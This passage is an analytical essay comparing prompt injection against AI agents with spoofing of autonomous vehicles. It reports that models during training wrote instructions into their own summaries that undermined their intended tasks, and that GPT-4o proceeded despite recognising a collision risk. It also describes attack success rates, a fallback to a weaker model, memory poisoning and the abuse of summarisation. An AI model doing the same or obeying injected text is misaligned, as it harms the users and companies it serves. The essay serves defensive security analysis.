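The clearest example comes from the coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1. When Anthropic's safety filter flags a request as possibly involving hacking, the product falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, none of which led to a breach.

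A test of Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have recorded an attack success rate of zero, but without the probes, 56.87% of attempts succeeded against the system users had. Nearly nine in ten attacks that reached the older model succeeded, probably because the attacker had trained against earlier Claude models. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, falling back to the older model made no noticeable difference.

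Attack success also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others.

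Fixed tests also become outdated. The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure for the same model was 4.8% in Anthropic's September card, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also changed how the testing handled fallbacks, so the new attacks may account for only part of the difference.

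This lesson is harder to apply to agents than to cars. All cars of one model and software version are nearly the same, so testers can learn a good deal about the rest by testing one. But each company connects its agents to different files, mailboxes and payment systems, and any of these can bring in hostile text. TechRepublic recommends testing those connections as well as the model. A laboratory can't do that for every customer, so the companies that deploy agents share the responsibility.

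### Memory keeps false claims as well as true ones

Wang and colleagues found spatial memorisation in three of their four cars, and it makes a real sign harder to hide and a false one more effective.

An agent's memory can likewise help it detect a forgery or lead it to accept one. In the bank-details example, a record of the supplier's account from earlier payments shows that the details have changed. But if the agent once stored a forged account number as the correct one, the next forged invoice would look right and a genuine one would look suspicious.

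When the text from an agent's long task nears the limit of what its model can handle at once, the system replaces the earlier material with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary may keep a claim but omit that it came from an unknown website. The agent then can't easily tell that the claim deserves less trust than the user's own words.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, drew attention to a related case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. During training, some of the company's models had written instructions into their own summaries, and these instructions undermined what the models were supposed to do. The case shows that a summary can pass on instructions as well as facts, but it isn't evidence that outsiders have exploited compaction, because no attacker was involved.

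The consequences can last longer for an agent than for a car. A car can discard a sign after passing the sign's location. An agent has no similar point at which to discard a fraudulent bank account number it has stored, and a stored instruction could affect tasks unrelated to the document it came from. Recording the source and date of each item, and rechecking important ones before acting on them, would limit the damage. Deleting all memory would be a poor solution because it would also erase the earlier payment records that could expose the fraud.

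### Stopping has costs too

Attackers trapped passengers in Waymo's cars by holding the cars in place. In an experiment, a false wall in lidar data kept a small automated vehicle stationary until the researchers ended the attack. Stopping was the cautious response in each case, but it let the attacker control when the vehicle could move.

An agent that stops whenever it reads something suspicious would give outsiders a similar power. Somebody could delay a company's payments or customer service by sending messages that look like attacks, without having to make the agent do anything harmful.

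A middle course is to ask a person. TechRepublic advises mandatory human approval for payments, data exports, changes of access and destructive operations. The rule used earlier for braking also helps in deciding when a check is worthwhile. If *p* is the probability that the new bank details are false, the agent should check when

*p* × loss from a false payment > (1 − *p*) × cost of an unnecessary check

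If the possible loss is €50,000 and a phone call costs €20 in staff time, checking is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.04%, which it almost always is for a large payment to a new account.

The calculation changes if the agent asks for approval of everything. A person who receives a hundred requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, may start approving them without reading them. Drivers and safety drivers become complacent in a similar way. Each extra request then makes the important ones less effective, and the formula doesn't account for this.

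Agents have an advantage over vehicles because most of their tasks can wait. An agent can usually pay an invoice an hour later without harm, while a car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger at once. Developers can therefore make agents stop more readily than cars, at least before an action that is hard to reverse. They need to take more care with tasks that are dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a company's files from one system to another.

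A fallback that keeps working at reduced capacity has its own risks. Switching to Claude Opus 4.8 let coding tasks continue when a filter flagged them, but that model was much easier to deceive.

### Distance, physics and text that gives orders

People who spoof vehicles usually have to be nearby. Someone has to set up a projector, stand at the roadside or put stickers on the road, and may be seen doing it. Radio spoofing can work from farther away, but even false satellite signals have a limited range.

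Text has no such limit. As Anthropic's system card notes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. The expected number of successes is

agents reached × success rate per agent

At the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's tests, an attack emailed to a thousand agents would succeed about twice, and one emailed to a million would succeed about 2,100 times. These figures are only illustrative, because most real attacks are weaker than those in such tests and email filters would block many copies. But a failure rate this low may still be too high for a widely used agent. A deceptive road sign can also affect many cars, but only those that pass it.

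Copying can help defenders too. A thousand identical emails are easier to notice than one, and a company can update all of its agents at once. But attackers can use software to vary the wording, so it is unclear which side gains more.

Physical limits expose some false sensor readings. A car near Kyiv can't reach Peru in a few seconds, so a reading that places it there must be wrong. Inertial sensors can also reveal that a vehicle hasn't moved as its lidar data implies. But a false bank account number given to an AI agent may not violate any comparable limit. Check digits catch typing errors, not a fraudster's real account number. The agent has to rely on weaker signs, such as a supplier changing its bank just before a large payment.

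The most important difference is that text can contain commands. A false lidar object can make a car brake or swerve, but it can't make the car unlock its doors or conceal what happened. With hostile text, an attacker can instruct an agent to use any tool it has. The damage therefore depends heavily on which tools the agent can use, and restricting them can reduce the damage even if the deception succeeds.

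These differences are a reason to doubt that methods from vehicle security will transfer. Burbano and colleagues argue that attacks on perception, such as false lidar points and deceptive road patches, do not carry over to machines in which a language model issues written commands between perception and control. They are also sceptical of simple defences, because authentication assumes a closed group of trusted people and filtering out all text would stop a vehicle from reading a legitimate roadworks sign.

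Others doubt that any current defence is adequate. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, August 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Eriksen, another specialist quoted by Fortune, said that traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, whereas AI browsers make the separation between trusted and untrusted content less clear because web content can shape what they do.

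Schneier's statement is still correct if "secure" means that no attack ever works, but it predates the large improvements of 2026. In the February tests of screen control, attackers eventually succeeded in most scenarios against Claude Opus 4.6. In September, they succeeded in two of 14 against Claude Fable 5.1. The two tests may have differed, but a gap that large probably comes partly from better models.

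The doubts are strongest for specific techniques. A lidar's pulse fingerprint has no direct equivalent in an email, and a defence trained to recognise projected pedestrians won't recognise a forged invoice. The five lessons are more general, and none depends on how a sensor works. But success in a car doesn't show that they improve agents, so they still have to be tested on agents.

Burbano and colleagues want a machine to judge whether an instruction is *appropriate* to its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. Their robotic-car test shows that this is difficult: GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision and still chose to go ahead. A fixed limit outside the model, such as an independent emergency brake or a cap on payments, would not depend on that judgement. But the limit would still need information that the attacker hasn't falsified, which the lane departure warning in the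 Toyota Camry test lacked.
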